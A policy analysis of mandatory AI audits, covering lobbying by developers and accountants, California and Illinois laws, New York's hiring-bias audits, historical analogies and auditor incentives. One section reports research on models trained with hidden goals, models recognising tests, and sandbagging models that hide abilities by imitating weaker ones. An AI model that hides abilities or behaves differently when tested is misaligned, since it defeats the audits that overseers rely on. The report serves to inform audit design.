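Fathom has an interest in finding agreement, since it has spent two years developing the model that it says everyone is converging on. It has also expanded its own request, and now argues that verification should be compulsory where the stakes are catastrophic. For ordinary injuries and property damage, it still prefers a voluntary system that rewards participants with market advantage, access to insurance and "legal clarity". SB 813 had already lost most of the protection in lawsuits that "legal clarity" refers to.

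### Accountants ask to be recognised

Accountants have been more careful about asking for a mandate. The American Institute of CPAs, which has more than 431,000 members and writes many of the profession's standards, wrote to the White House in March 2025 about its planned AI policy. AICPA (2025) argued that certified public accountants were well suited to check AI systems because they already follow rules on independence, have their quality controls reviewed by outsiders every three years, and can bring in computer scientists where they lack the knowledge. The letter did not ask the government to make anyone buy an audit, but it suggested that any official scheme could adopt the institute's standards "by reference", meaning that the law would cite those standards instead of setting out its own.

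If a government did that, accountants could begin work with rules they already knew, while other evaluators would have to learn them. The profession would also keep much of its influence over what counts as a proper audit. The government would get a tested set of rules without having to write one.

The same letter explains why the rulebook may not be enough. Under AICPA's standards, an accountant can only judge something against suitable criteria, which must be relevant, unbiased, complete, and precise enough for different people to measure the same thing reasonably consistently. A developer's written procedures can meet these requirements fairly easily. An accountant can check whether the company ran the tests it promised and whether the right manager signed the result. Suitable criteria are much harder to find for judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Accountants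 are therefore likely to be better at auditing a company's conduct than at judging its models.

California's accountants put the request more bluntly. CalCPA's *Building Trust in Emerging Systems* (2026), a one-page handout for legislators, calls the profession's framework "plug-and-play" and urges the state to build on it. It also warns against letting in providers "that lack comparable independence, ethical and professional standards, and regulatory oversight". CalCPA is thus asking the state both to recognise accountants and to limit their competitors. The second request is for what George Stigler called control over entry.

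Yet CalCPA also tells legislators not to move too quickly, because standards for AI are still developing. This advice would be odd if CalCPA only wanted early business for accountants. It may also worry about accountants signing opinions that nobody can support. Delay would also give accounting firms time to hire the technical staff that specialist evaluators already have.

Accounting firms are already selling AI assurance without waiting for the law. National Law Review's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* names PwC, one of the four largest accounting networks, as a firm that offers it. The Center for Audit Quality (2025), which speaks for auditors of public companies, calls them "uniquely positioned" to provide it. "Uniquely" is hard to defend when non-profits such as METR already evaluate frontier models.

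*Building the architecture before the crash*, an opinion article in Accounting Today, is more open about where a mandate might come from. It says that independent verification existed before the American securities laws of 1933 and 1934 made it compulsory. The stock market crash had created the political will, and the profession had its methods ready. The article predicts that AI will follow the same course. This is one writer's opinion, but it would explain why accountants might seek recognition now and rely on a later disaster or legislature to create demand for their services.

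### California decides who may sell an audit

AB 1405 gave the accountants much of what they had asked for. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering with the state, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registration therefore works as a licence to sell audits, though the act calls the system a registry.

The licence is easy to get. An auditor pays a fee that covers the state's costs and submits its contact details, its certifications and a description of its methods and the standards it uses. The act requires no examination, but it forbids auditors to review their own work or to have interests that would impair their independence, though they may accept reasonable payment from the client. An earlier version would have stopped an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars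 individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

Licensed accountants must also register, but the act treats them as meeting its requirements on independence and report contents if they address the required subject and follow their own professional standards, including those of the American Institute of CPAs. If the state agency finds that an accountant has broken the act, it refers the matter to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures. The agency can remove other auditors from the registry.

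There is a reasonable case for this, since accountants already answer to a regulator and a second set of independence rules might add cost without making them more honest. But the arrangement closely resembles what the institute had suggested to the White House, and it gives a private association of accountants some say over what Californian law requires of its members. Specialist AI auditors get no such say, but they do get a public register that gives them some standing. That may be why Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms, supported the companion bill, SB 813.

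The licence's value depends on its scope. It covers only audits in the narrow sense also used in SB 813, meaning reviews of a company's internal controls for complying with state law. A laboratory that tests a model for dangerous abilities without judging those controls would seem to fall outside it. The act therefore restricts the part of the market that accountants are best placed to serve and leaves technical testing open to anyone.

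Business groups opposed the bill on grounds that partly helped the accountants. The Business Software Alliance (2025) wrote to the Senate Appropriations Committee to oppose it. A joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". The groups wanted auditors to be certified professionals who kept their clients' secrets and faced legal consequences for misconduct. Licensed accountants largely fit this description, and the final act, which defers to accounting standards, is closer to it than the 2025 drafts were.

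The state was also concerned about cost. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for the version of the bill it was considering. The act lets the agency recover reasonable costs through fees, so if the number of auditors stays small, each may have to pay a high registration fee.

### Illinois requires the purchase

Illinois went further than California when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law requires frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year to buy an annual audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, and the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

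A first fine would be at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and larger developers would hardly notice it. The law probably relies more on embarrassment than on fines, since developers must publish a summary of the auditor's findings.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which studied the Illinois bill for comparison, an audit report must give findings on compliance, describe the auditor's methods, name the people who did the work, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The first part of that phrase is the name of the rulebook financial auditors use. Frontier AI has no equivalent, so the law's wording favours accountants even though it doesn't mention them.

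The audit also requires less of developers than some of them say they would accept. The Illinois auditor checks whether a company has kept its own commitments, whereas Anthropic's framework would have the evaluator judge independently how dangerous the models are. Vague commitments could make the Illinois audit easier to pass, although the developer would have to publish them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for SB 315 therefore shows that they will accept an audit of compliance, but it is weaker evidence that they would welcome a stricter one.

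TechNet objected even to this, on much the same grounds as NetChoice. According to Capitol News Illinois, TechNet's representative said auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". The objection has some merit, but most companies that use or sell AI software would never meet the law's revenue and model thresholds. Trade groups may have been thinking of the next bill, which could reach more of their members. They also complain about differences between state laws, which companies that operate nationally have good reason to dislike.

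### Audit clauses that did not survive

Illinois is an exception. New York's legislature initially passed a similar requirement in its RAISE Act, but the clause was dropped during months of negotiation that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

California legislators also removed audit requirements from several AI bills. An earlier version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, required large developers to hire an auditor every year and send the results to the Attorney General. An earlier version of SB 243, on companion chatbots, required regular audits and a free public summary. Both became law without those clauses. SB 503, on bias in health care, lost its audit requirement before it reached the Assembly floor. AB 1064, on chatbots for children, lost its audit requirement before Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. By July 2026,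 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection could not name any enacted California law that required an independent audit of an AI system.

The committee thought the trade groups' letter on AB 1405 might explain this record. On that view, legislators held back because nobody had settled who could do the audits and how. This is plausible, but it relies on groups that had their own reasons to oppose audits. The argument can also become circular, because few people will train as AI auditors until someone has to hire them, and opponents can then cite the lack of auditors as a reason not to require audits. The same groups opposed AB 1405, which was meant to break this circle by setting rules for auditors first, though they could fairly reply that its early drafts set too few.

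Two other states have taken smaller steps. According to Fathom, Virginia ordered a formal study of independent verification in April 2026, and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May. Connecticut will set the safety outcomes, independent experts will check products against them, and companies that take part will earn a mark of trust. The pilot could be more informative than the study because it will show how many companies want a certificate whose main benefit is a better reputation.

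TechNet already objects to the pilot. It told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the Connecticut scheme, a similar proposal in Ohio and SB 813 rested on different assumptions and might end up with incompatible requirements. A shared national standard would solve that problem, but it would also make the contest over who writes the standard more important.

### What developers buy without a mandate

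Some checking of frontier models already happens without any legal duty. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, covers how to select external reviewers and what access to give them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. The company cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

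OpenAI followed in November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company as assessors, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These agreements weaken the claim that nobody can evaluate a frontier developer, and they show that a developer will sometimes give evaluators access without a law requiring it. But the market is very small, with two companies and a handful of evaluators, one of which, METR, works at both. The developer chooses the evaluator, negotiates the scope and can decline to renew. A careless developer, the kind the public would most like someone to examine, can decline to take part.

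The agreements also mean that a mandate would cost Anthropic and OpenAI less than it would cost a rival without them, because the two companies have already done much of the work of giving outsiders access. This gives them a commercial reason to support a mandate, but having done that work is equally consistent with a sincere belief that outside checks are necessary. Either way, they would pay for part of what they ask for, while accountants and verifiers would earn money from it.

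| Asker | Request | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A mandate to engage an independent evaluator, with options for blocking dangerous releases | Rivals must accept checks that it already accepts voluntarily | Evaluation costs, public criticism, fines that rise with revenue and possibly a ban on new releases |
| OpenAI | A mandate for annual audits and certified technical assessments; government evaluation that is only advisory | One national set of rules, control over release, and an advantage in sales to government over unevaluated rivals | Audit and assessment costs, and publication of the government's findings |
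| Google DeepMind | Flexible standards | Freedom to choose how to meet them | Little, unless a later law makes the standards binding |
| Fathom | A mandate for catastrophic risks; voluntary verification with rewards for other harms | Demand for the kind of verifier it has promoted, and perhaps a role as one | Damage to its reputation if verifiers prove lenient |
| American Institute of CPAs and CalCPA | Recognition of accountants and their standards; CalCPA also wants less regulated providers kept out | New work, influence over the rules and fewer competitors | Investment in technical staff, and blame for audits that miss a danger |
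| California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet | Established standards and qualified auditors before any state scheme | Members avoid or postpone the expense | Careful members get no official credit for being careful |

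## Testing whether the required product reduces harm

To check whether a required product reduces harm, a legislator has to name the harm, choose a way to measure it, and trace each step by which buying the product would reduce that harm.

Some products reduce harm directly. A device on a car's exhaust removes pollution while the engine runs, and an inspector can measure what comes out of the tailpipe. An audit produces a report, which reduces harm only if someone acts on it. The company may fix the fault, a regulator may punish the company, or customers may go elsewhere. If none of these happens, even an accurate audit has cost money without preventing any harm.

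### Catalytic converters

In the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970, Congress ordered carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by 90 per cent by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90 per cent by the 1976 model year. The law limited emissions and let manufacturers choose the technology. In practice they needed catalytic converters, which use metals such as platinum to turn exhaust gases into less harmful ones.

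The carmakers asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for more time to meet its exhaust limits. Engelhard, a company that made catalysts, told the agency that the technology could already meet them. Engelhard stood to make a great deal of money if the EPA believed it, but the agency could check the claim because engineers could run a car on rollers and measure the exhaust. The EPA refused the delay, then granted one year with looser interim limits after a court told it to reconsider. Even the interim limits were strict enough that most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975.

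The EPA says new cars are roughly 99 per cent cleaner than 1970 models for common pollutants. Converters account for only part of that improvement, since fuel injection, engine computers and cleaner fuel also helped. Converters also helped reduce lead exposure, though that was not their main purpose. Lead ruins a converter, so petrol stations had to sell unleaded fuel, and the average American's blood lead fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980.

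The converter makers formed a trade association in 1976, now called the Manufacturers of Emission Controls Association, which has supported tighter limits for cars and diesel engines. Each tighter limit gives its members more to sell. But their interest matches the public's here, because a tighter limit on measured emissions should also make the air cleaner.

Even a good measure can mislead if companies learn to satisfy the test. In 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had exposed the gap by measuring exhaust on the road.

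### Airbags

Allstate, one of the car insurers that campaigned for airbags, advertised their benefits in the 1970s, while most carmakers resisted them. In 1977 the Department of Transportation required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts, phased in from the 1982 model year. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the department's road safety agency, cancelled the rule in 1981, and State Farm and other insurers sued.

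Carmakers planned to meet the rule almost entirely with automatic belts that people could detach. The agency reasoned that if many people detached them, buyers would pay for the equipment and few lives would be saved. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that this could not justify dropping the whole rule. The agency had found that airbags worked, and airbags don't depend on the driver's habits, yet it had never considered requiring airbags alone. All nine justices agreed on that point. The Court ordered the agency to reconsider and give proper reasons, but did not order the government to require airbags. Congress required airbags in a 1991 law that covered all new cars by the 1998 model year.

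NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives between 1987 and 2017. Nobody can identify those survivors, so the agency estimates how many people would have died in similar crashes without an airbag. It calculates that an airbag reduces the risk of death by about 14 per cent for an unbelted driver and about 11 per cent for a belted one.

This is a success, but a smaller one than the government predicted. In 1977 it expected airbags and automatic belts together to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. NHTSA estimated that frontal airbags prevented 2,790 deaths in 2017. The comparison is rough, because the forecast included automatic belts and far more people now wear ordinary ones. Still, it makes sense to adjust a forecast downward when it was made in support of a mandate, even if the product is good.

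Early airbags also killed people. NHTSA attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008, many of them children, to airbags inflating in low-speed crashes. Most of the deaths were in vehicles built before 1998. The original standard used a crash test with an unbelted dummy the size of an average man, and stopping the dummy required a bag that inflated with enough force to kill a child sitting close to it, even in a minor collision. NHTSA allowed weaker airbags in 1997, and in 2000 it adopted a rule requiring tests with dummies the size of small women and children. Regulators could correct the standard, which had protected people the size of the original dummy but endangered some smaller people, because investigators had recorded how the victims died.

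### New York requires an audit of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the hiring start-up Pymetrics lobbied for, took effect in July 2023. Employers must have an independent auditor test their hiring software for bias every year, post a summary of the results online, and tell candidates that they use the software.

The harm is discrimination, which the audits are meant to reduce indirectly. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, explain that the law relies on job seekers to read the audits and make informed choices, which should push employers and vendors towards fairer tools. The law doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool that performs badly.

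Software vendors mostly accepted the idea. O'Brien reported that HireVue, which sells a video interview platform, welcomed a law that would hold every vendor to standards HireVue claimed to have always supported. BABL AI (2022), which audits algorithms and later became one of the three busiest auditors under the law, told the city that the law would strengthen "the market position of vendors that invest in thorough due diligence".

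The city's detailed rules were more contested. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners and analysed 46 public comments on the last draft. Vendors wanted narrower definitions, more exceptions and more control over the audit, while audit firms argued for independent auditors. In its *Feedback letter to NYC DCWP*, sent to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that the definition of an independent auditor was too restrictive and would raise costs. At a public hearing in January 2023, one speaker asked the city to let companies use their own staff as auditors if those staff had not helped develop the tool (transcript, DCWP 2023).

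The final rules required an auditor with no financial stake in the employer or the tool, which was broadly what the auditors had wanted. But the rules covered a tool only if it dominated the hiring decision, a limit the vendors had wanted. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, most speakers at the hearing had warned that this wording would exempt many tools, because human judgement nearly always plays a part. The law therefore created a market for outside auditors but let most potential customers avoid an audit.

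### What the bias audit measures

The central figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the software favours different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives an example. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the software advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. When a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

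Under the federal "four-fifths rule", officials generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination that needs investigating. This is only a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no pass mark.

The audit reports this ratio but does not have to show whether the software picks people who can do the job. It can also omit groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, which often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results. As Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the rules do not specify whether the auditor should examine the software alone or the whole hiring decision. Employers also do not have to report how human recruiters treat the same groups, so an applicant who sees a poor ratio can't tell whether a human would be fairer.

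Missing data can make even the reported ratio unreliable. Suppose the employer in the example also had 50 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them, women's selection rate would fall to 40 out of 150 and their impact ratio to 0.53. If all 50 were women and the software advanced them, the ratio would rise to 1.2. Both cases are extreme, but the published ratio would be 0.8 in either one.

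### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers software that "substantially assists" or replaces human decisions. Under the city's rules, it applies when an employer relies only on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer that ranks applicants mainly by the software's score therefore needs an audit, but one that uses the same product and gives an interview slightly more weight does not. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

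In late 2023 Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers that had openings in New York at the time, only 14 had posted an audit. The search was imperfect, since each student spent at most half an hour on an employer, and a later survey turned up two more reports. But job seekers would have the same trouble finding the reports.

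These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs was not covered. Of 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. This also makes it impossible to measure the law's effect on discrimination, since nobody knows how many tools the law should cover.

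Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audit reports that researchers found were below 0.8, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Withholding an audit could make financial sense for an employer, because the city's fines come to at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

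Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found that in 53 per cent of them, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8. This looks worse than the earlier finding but is compatible with it, because an audit counts towards the 53 per cent if just one of its many ratios is low. Some employers do publish unfavourable results, but we can't tell from these audits how many keep them private.

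The quality of the audits is also in doubt. In 83 per cent of them, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for a large majority. One auditor said tools had "passed" despite lacking this information for most applicants. Another audit used scores from a random number generator in place of real ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing data could move the results. In the worst case, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Assuming the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, 28 per cent could have been.

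Some of these problems come from careless work, but an auditor can follow the rules and still produce a misleading result. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could easily choose the rows of data that made a client look good. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes limits in the law's data requirements, metrics and coverage of different groups, even though it comes from a company that sells software for complying with the law.

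### Weak enforcement, and a possible change

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to find violations, a poor method for this law because the people affected can rarely tell that it has been broken. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement ineffective.

The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring software, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. Part of the failure came from the department not using its own enforcement workbook or consulting the city's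 technology office.

The department accepted most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff and, where appropriate, ask for demonstrations of the tools. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt advised employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. Their advice was reasonable, although they were writing for DCI Consulting, which had produced a fifth of the audit reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection and would probably gain customers from stronger enforcement.

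WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. Automated decisions are among his early priorities, and WilmerHale advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. Better enforcement should produce more audits and fewer bad ones. But the department still could not require a fairer tool, because the law sets no minimum ratio, and the law would still not cover employers whose use of the software really does fall outside its definition.

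The law may have done some good already. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, and some auditors said their work had made clients think harder about how they used AI. But if an employer replaces biased software with a more biased recruiter, applicants are worse off, and the published audits wouldn't show it.

### What an audit of a frontier model can detect

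*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes audits of a frontier developer's governance, security and models. The annual compliance audit in Illinois is mainly a governance audit.

Such an audit can show that a company skipped a promised test, ran it only after release, or left a bad result out of its published report. But if the test was too easy to reveal the danger, the company has kept its promise and can pass the audit with a dangerous model.

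Testing the model addresses the danger more directly. If the model completes a dangerous task, the tester has good evidence that it can do so. Failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the tester may have prompted it badly, given it poor tools or stopped too early. But failure is the result a developer would most like to show a regulator or a court.

The auditor's access also matters. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth team failed, and it could only send the model questions and read its answers. One experiment with four teams cannot give a reliable success rate, but it suggests that a law requiring an audit should also say what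 the auditor may see.

A harder problem is that models can sometimes recognise a test, much as Volkswagen's software did. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could distinguish tests from ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect tests, but a model may acquire this ability without anyone intending it. In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review backed by many governments, warned that this behaviour had become more common and that testing before release could miss dangerous abilities.

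A model that recognises a test may not cheat on it, but Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, showed how hard it would be to catch one that did. One team trained models to hide their abilities, and another tried to identify them. Questioning the models did not reliably work, because the deceptive ones could imitate weaker models. Further training on correct answers was better at bringing out the hidden abilities, but it could also improve honest models and so cast suspicion on them. An auditor who is allowed only to question a model cannot use this method.

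Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those requiring deep access, and that private firms handle most governance and security audits under public oversight. They base this on a comparison of nine industries, including aviation, which found that government is more involved when the risks are severe and the information is sensitive. The study compares who does the auditing but does not measure whether the audits work, so it is better evidence for this division of labour than for the value of the audits.

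In the experiments with deliberately flawed models, the researchers knew which flaws they had hidden, so they could check who found them. A government could test auditors the same way, using similar models or company records with planted errors, before approving an auditor and at intervals afterwards. Planted flaws might be easier to find than real ones, so a good score would not prove much, but an auditor that missed most of them should not be allowed to certify companies or their products.

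### Whether a weak first standard gets better

Defenders of a weak mandate can reply that regulation has to start somewhere. One practitioner told Groves and colleagues that Local Law 144 was like the first pancake, which always turns out badly but makes the later ones better. Farley and Lansang (2025) argue more fully in *AI Auditing* that mandatory audits, with professional standards and government oversight, could start a "virtuous cycle" in which the public comes to value audits, mandates expand and the technology improves.

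Catalytic converters and airbags give this argument some support. The first converters did little about nitrogen oxides, but later designs removed them too, and airbags became less dangerous to children. But in both cases the government kept measuring the result and had the power to tighten the standard. The converter makers' lobbying helped because a stricter limit required a better product, while auditors have less reason to lobby for a stricter audit.

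New York's audits could show whether the market is improving the product. If it is, newer audits should include fewer applicants of unknown race or sex, the same tools should show better ratios on new data, and reviewers should find fewer mistakes. The early signs are mixed at best. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023, and some of those seemed to reuse data from the same period. The Comptroller's review found 17 problems in 32 audits, so another review of 32 could show whether that number had fallen.

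Illinois could collect a baseline too, because its audits do not begin until 2028. The state could record how often developers now miss their published safety commitments and how long they take to correct a failure, then compare those figures with the ones from after the audits become compulsory. Better figures would show that companies were keeping their commitments more often. The state would also have to test the models to learn whether they were becoming safer.

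## Testing whether a paid checker will be strict

An audit can reduce harm only if the auditor is willing to report bad news. In most audit markets, the company being audited chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same auditor next year, so an auditor can lose income by doing the job properly. The people who rely on the audit, such as investors, patients or a factory's neighbours, usually have no say in these decisions.

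If clients leave strict auditors for lenient ones, the lenient firms will grow and the strict ones will shrink, even if nobody takes a bribe and every auditor believes its own reports.

### The price of failing a client

Suppose an auditor expects to earn a profit of $1 million a year from an AI developer for the next five years, and then finds a serious failure. If the auditor reports it, the developer will hire someone else, and the auditor will lose $5 million. If the auditor passes the developer, there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will find out, which would cost the auditor $20 million in damages, fines and lost business. The expected loss from passing the developer is therefore $1 million, which is $4 million less than the loss from reporting the failure.

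An auditor who cares only about money will be lenient whenever the future profit from the client exceeds the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty. A remedy has to change one of those three quantities.

| Arrangement | Profit lost by failing the client | Expected penalty for a false pass | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses and pays | $5m | 5% of $20m = $1m | Leniency, by $4m |
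| Same, but no bonus for a pass | $5m | $1m | Leniency, by $4m |
| Auditor also risks a licence worth $40m | $5m | 5% of $60m = $3m | Leniency, by $2m |
| Penalty raised to $100m | $5m | 5% of $100m = $5m | Neither |
| Forced change of auditor in a year | $1m | $1m | Neither |
| Second team repeats a fifth of audits | $5m | 24% of $20m = $4.8m | Leniency, by $0.2m |
| Regulator assigns the auditor, who is paid from a common fund | $0 | $1m | Strictness, by $1m |
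| Assignment, common fund and repeat checks | $0 | $4.8m | Strictness, by $4.8m |

These figures are invented. A real auditor would not be certain of losing the client, and most auditors also care about their work for its own sake. But the figures help explain why some popular remedies have little effect. SB 813's ban on fees that depend on the result, for example, would not stop a strict auditor from losing the $5 million in future business.

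A larger penalty works only if the auditor can pay it. A firm with $30 million in assets and insurance combined would lose no more from a $100 million judgment than from a $30 million one. Forced rotation of auditors reduces how much an auditor can lose from any one client, but a reputation for leniency may still attract new clients.

Repeat checks raise a lenient auditor's chance of being caught. If 20 per cent of audits are repeated and the second team always catches a false pass, the chance rises from 5 per cent to 24 per cent, because the other 80 per cent of audits still carry the original 5 per cent chance.

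An assigned auditor doesn't have to fear losing the client, but with a guaranteed fee it can save money by doing a superficial audit. If a thorough audit costs $1.5 million more than a superficial one, an expected penalty of $1 million is too small to make the auditor do the work, but $4.8 million is enough. Assignment and repeat checks therefore work better together.

### How accountants won the 1933 audit requirement

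When Congress wrote the Securities Act of 1933, after the stock market crash, it considered avoiding the conflict by having government employees audit companies. The law's drafters had first wanted audits only where a company's statements looked doubtful, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards Setting*.

In his testimony, Colonel Arthur Carter persuaded senators to give the work to private accountants. He was president of the New York State Society of Certified Public Accountants and managing partner of the accounting firm Haskins & Sells, which later became part of Deloitte. According to the American Accounting Association's *Arthur Hazelton Carter*, accountants know him best for this testimony and for promoting mandatory corporate audits.

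*The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors* (Wiesen, 1978) quotes the hearing at length. Carter said a company's usual accountants already knew its business and could examine it faster and more cheaply than the government could. He doubted that good accountants would leave their practices for government jobs, and said Washington would need more buildings to house them. The committee also heard that 85 per cent of companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had independent audits. When Senator Alben Barkley asked who audited the auditors, Carter replied, "Our conscience."

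The senators asked about cost and competence but gave little attention to independence, although government auditors would not have taken their pay directly from the companies they examined. At one point the chairman told Carter to hurry up. Congress thus wrote the payment conflict into American law with very little discussion. The American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, published Wiesen's study, so this account is unlikely to be hostile to the profession.

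Carter had an obvious interest, but he was right that the government's plan was weak. Congress expected to pay its auditors from companies' securities registration fees, which would have covered only very limited audits. A better-funded public system was possible, since government examiners inspect American banks, as Corporate Crime Reporter's *Reforms of the Auditing Profession* (2018) points out.

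The 1933 act gave accountants a reason beyond conscience to be strict. It made them liable to investors for false statements in the accounts they certified, unless they had made a reasonable investigation. British law did not impose a similar liability on experts until 1948. George May, the senior partner of Price Waterhouse, called the American rule "unduly drastic", which suggests that accountants expected it to affect them.

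### Customers who want only the certificate

Most American public companies bought audits before the law required them, and they chose auditors who showed signs of independence and competence, according to *Public Company Auditing Around Securities Exchange Act*. This is good evidence for the defence of paid auditors. A company that wants investors' money has a reason to hire an auditor investors trust.

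A mandate adds customers who have no such reason. Breuer, Le and Vetter (2023) studied what these customers buy in *Audit Mandates, Audit Firms, and Auditors*. European Union law requires limited-liability companies to have their accounts audited but lets member states exempt smaller private companies. Each country sets its own size thresholds and has changed them over time, so the researchers could compare markets where the mandate covered more companies with those where it covered fewer.

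In a German sample, Breuer and colleagues found that the mandate made a company above the threshold 63 percentage points more likely to have an audit. But among audited companies, those just above the threshold were much less likely to use one of the four largest accounting firms than those just below it, which had chosen to be audited. Companies that bought an audit only because the law required it seem to have looked for a cheap one.

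Across the EU, when an audit mandate covered another 10 per cent of a country's companies, the number of audit firms rose by 7 per cent. Existing firms took on more clients and staff, but the average auditor's wage fell, which is consistent with the market growing mainly at the cheap end. The audit industry benefited most clearly, and the researchers found no significant benefit to productivity, tax collection or the well-being of the companies and the people who deal with them.

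The study infers audit quality from the type of firm and its staff. It did not repeat the audits to see what they missed, and a small firm can do careful work. Frontier developers are also far larger than the companies near these thresholds, and more people would notice if one hired an obscure auditor. Still, a developer that wants only to satisfy the law has the same reason to hire a cheap auditor, and Illinois has no licensing rule for AI auditors that would stop it.

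Demarigny (2024), in *Audit expansion and the 'butterfly effect'*, argues that auditors have little reason to compete on quality in a market with very few of them, and sees a high risk of "audit capture". The paper looks at the audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of the largest online platforms and search engines. There were then 19 such services, and few firms could afford the investment needed to audit them. The market for frontier AI audits would have even fewer customers. Demarigny worked for Mazars, a smaller competitor of the four largest accounting firms, and some of the reforms he lists, including a cap on any one firm's market share, would help such competitors.

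### Credit ratings

A credit-rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Agencies once sold these ratings to investors, but in the early 1970s they began charging the borrowers instead. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, let securities firms hold less capital against bonds with good ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies. Other regulators used ratings in their rules too, and many investors could hold only bonds with a good enough rating from an approved agency.

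The first agencies on the SEC's list were Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. A borrower could legally sell bonds without a rating, but would lose many possible buyers. The rules therefore worked much like a mandate to buy ratings combined with a licence to sell them.

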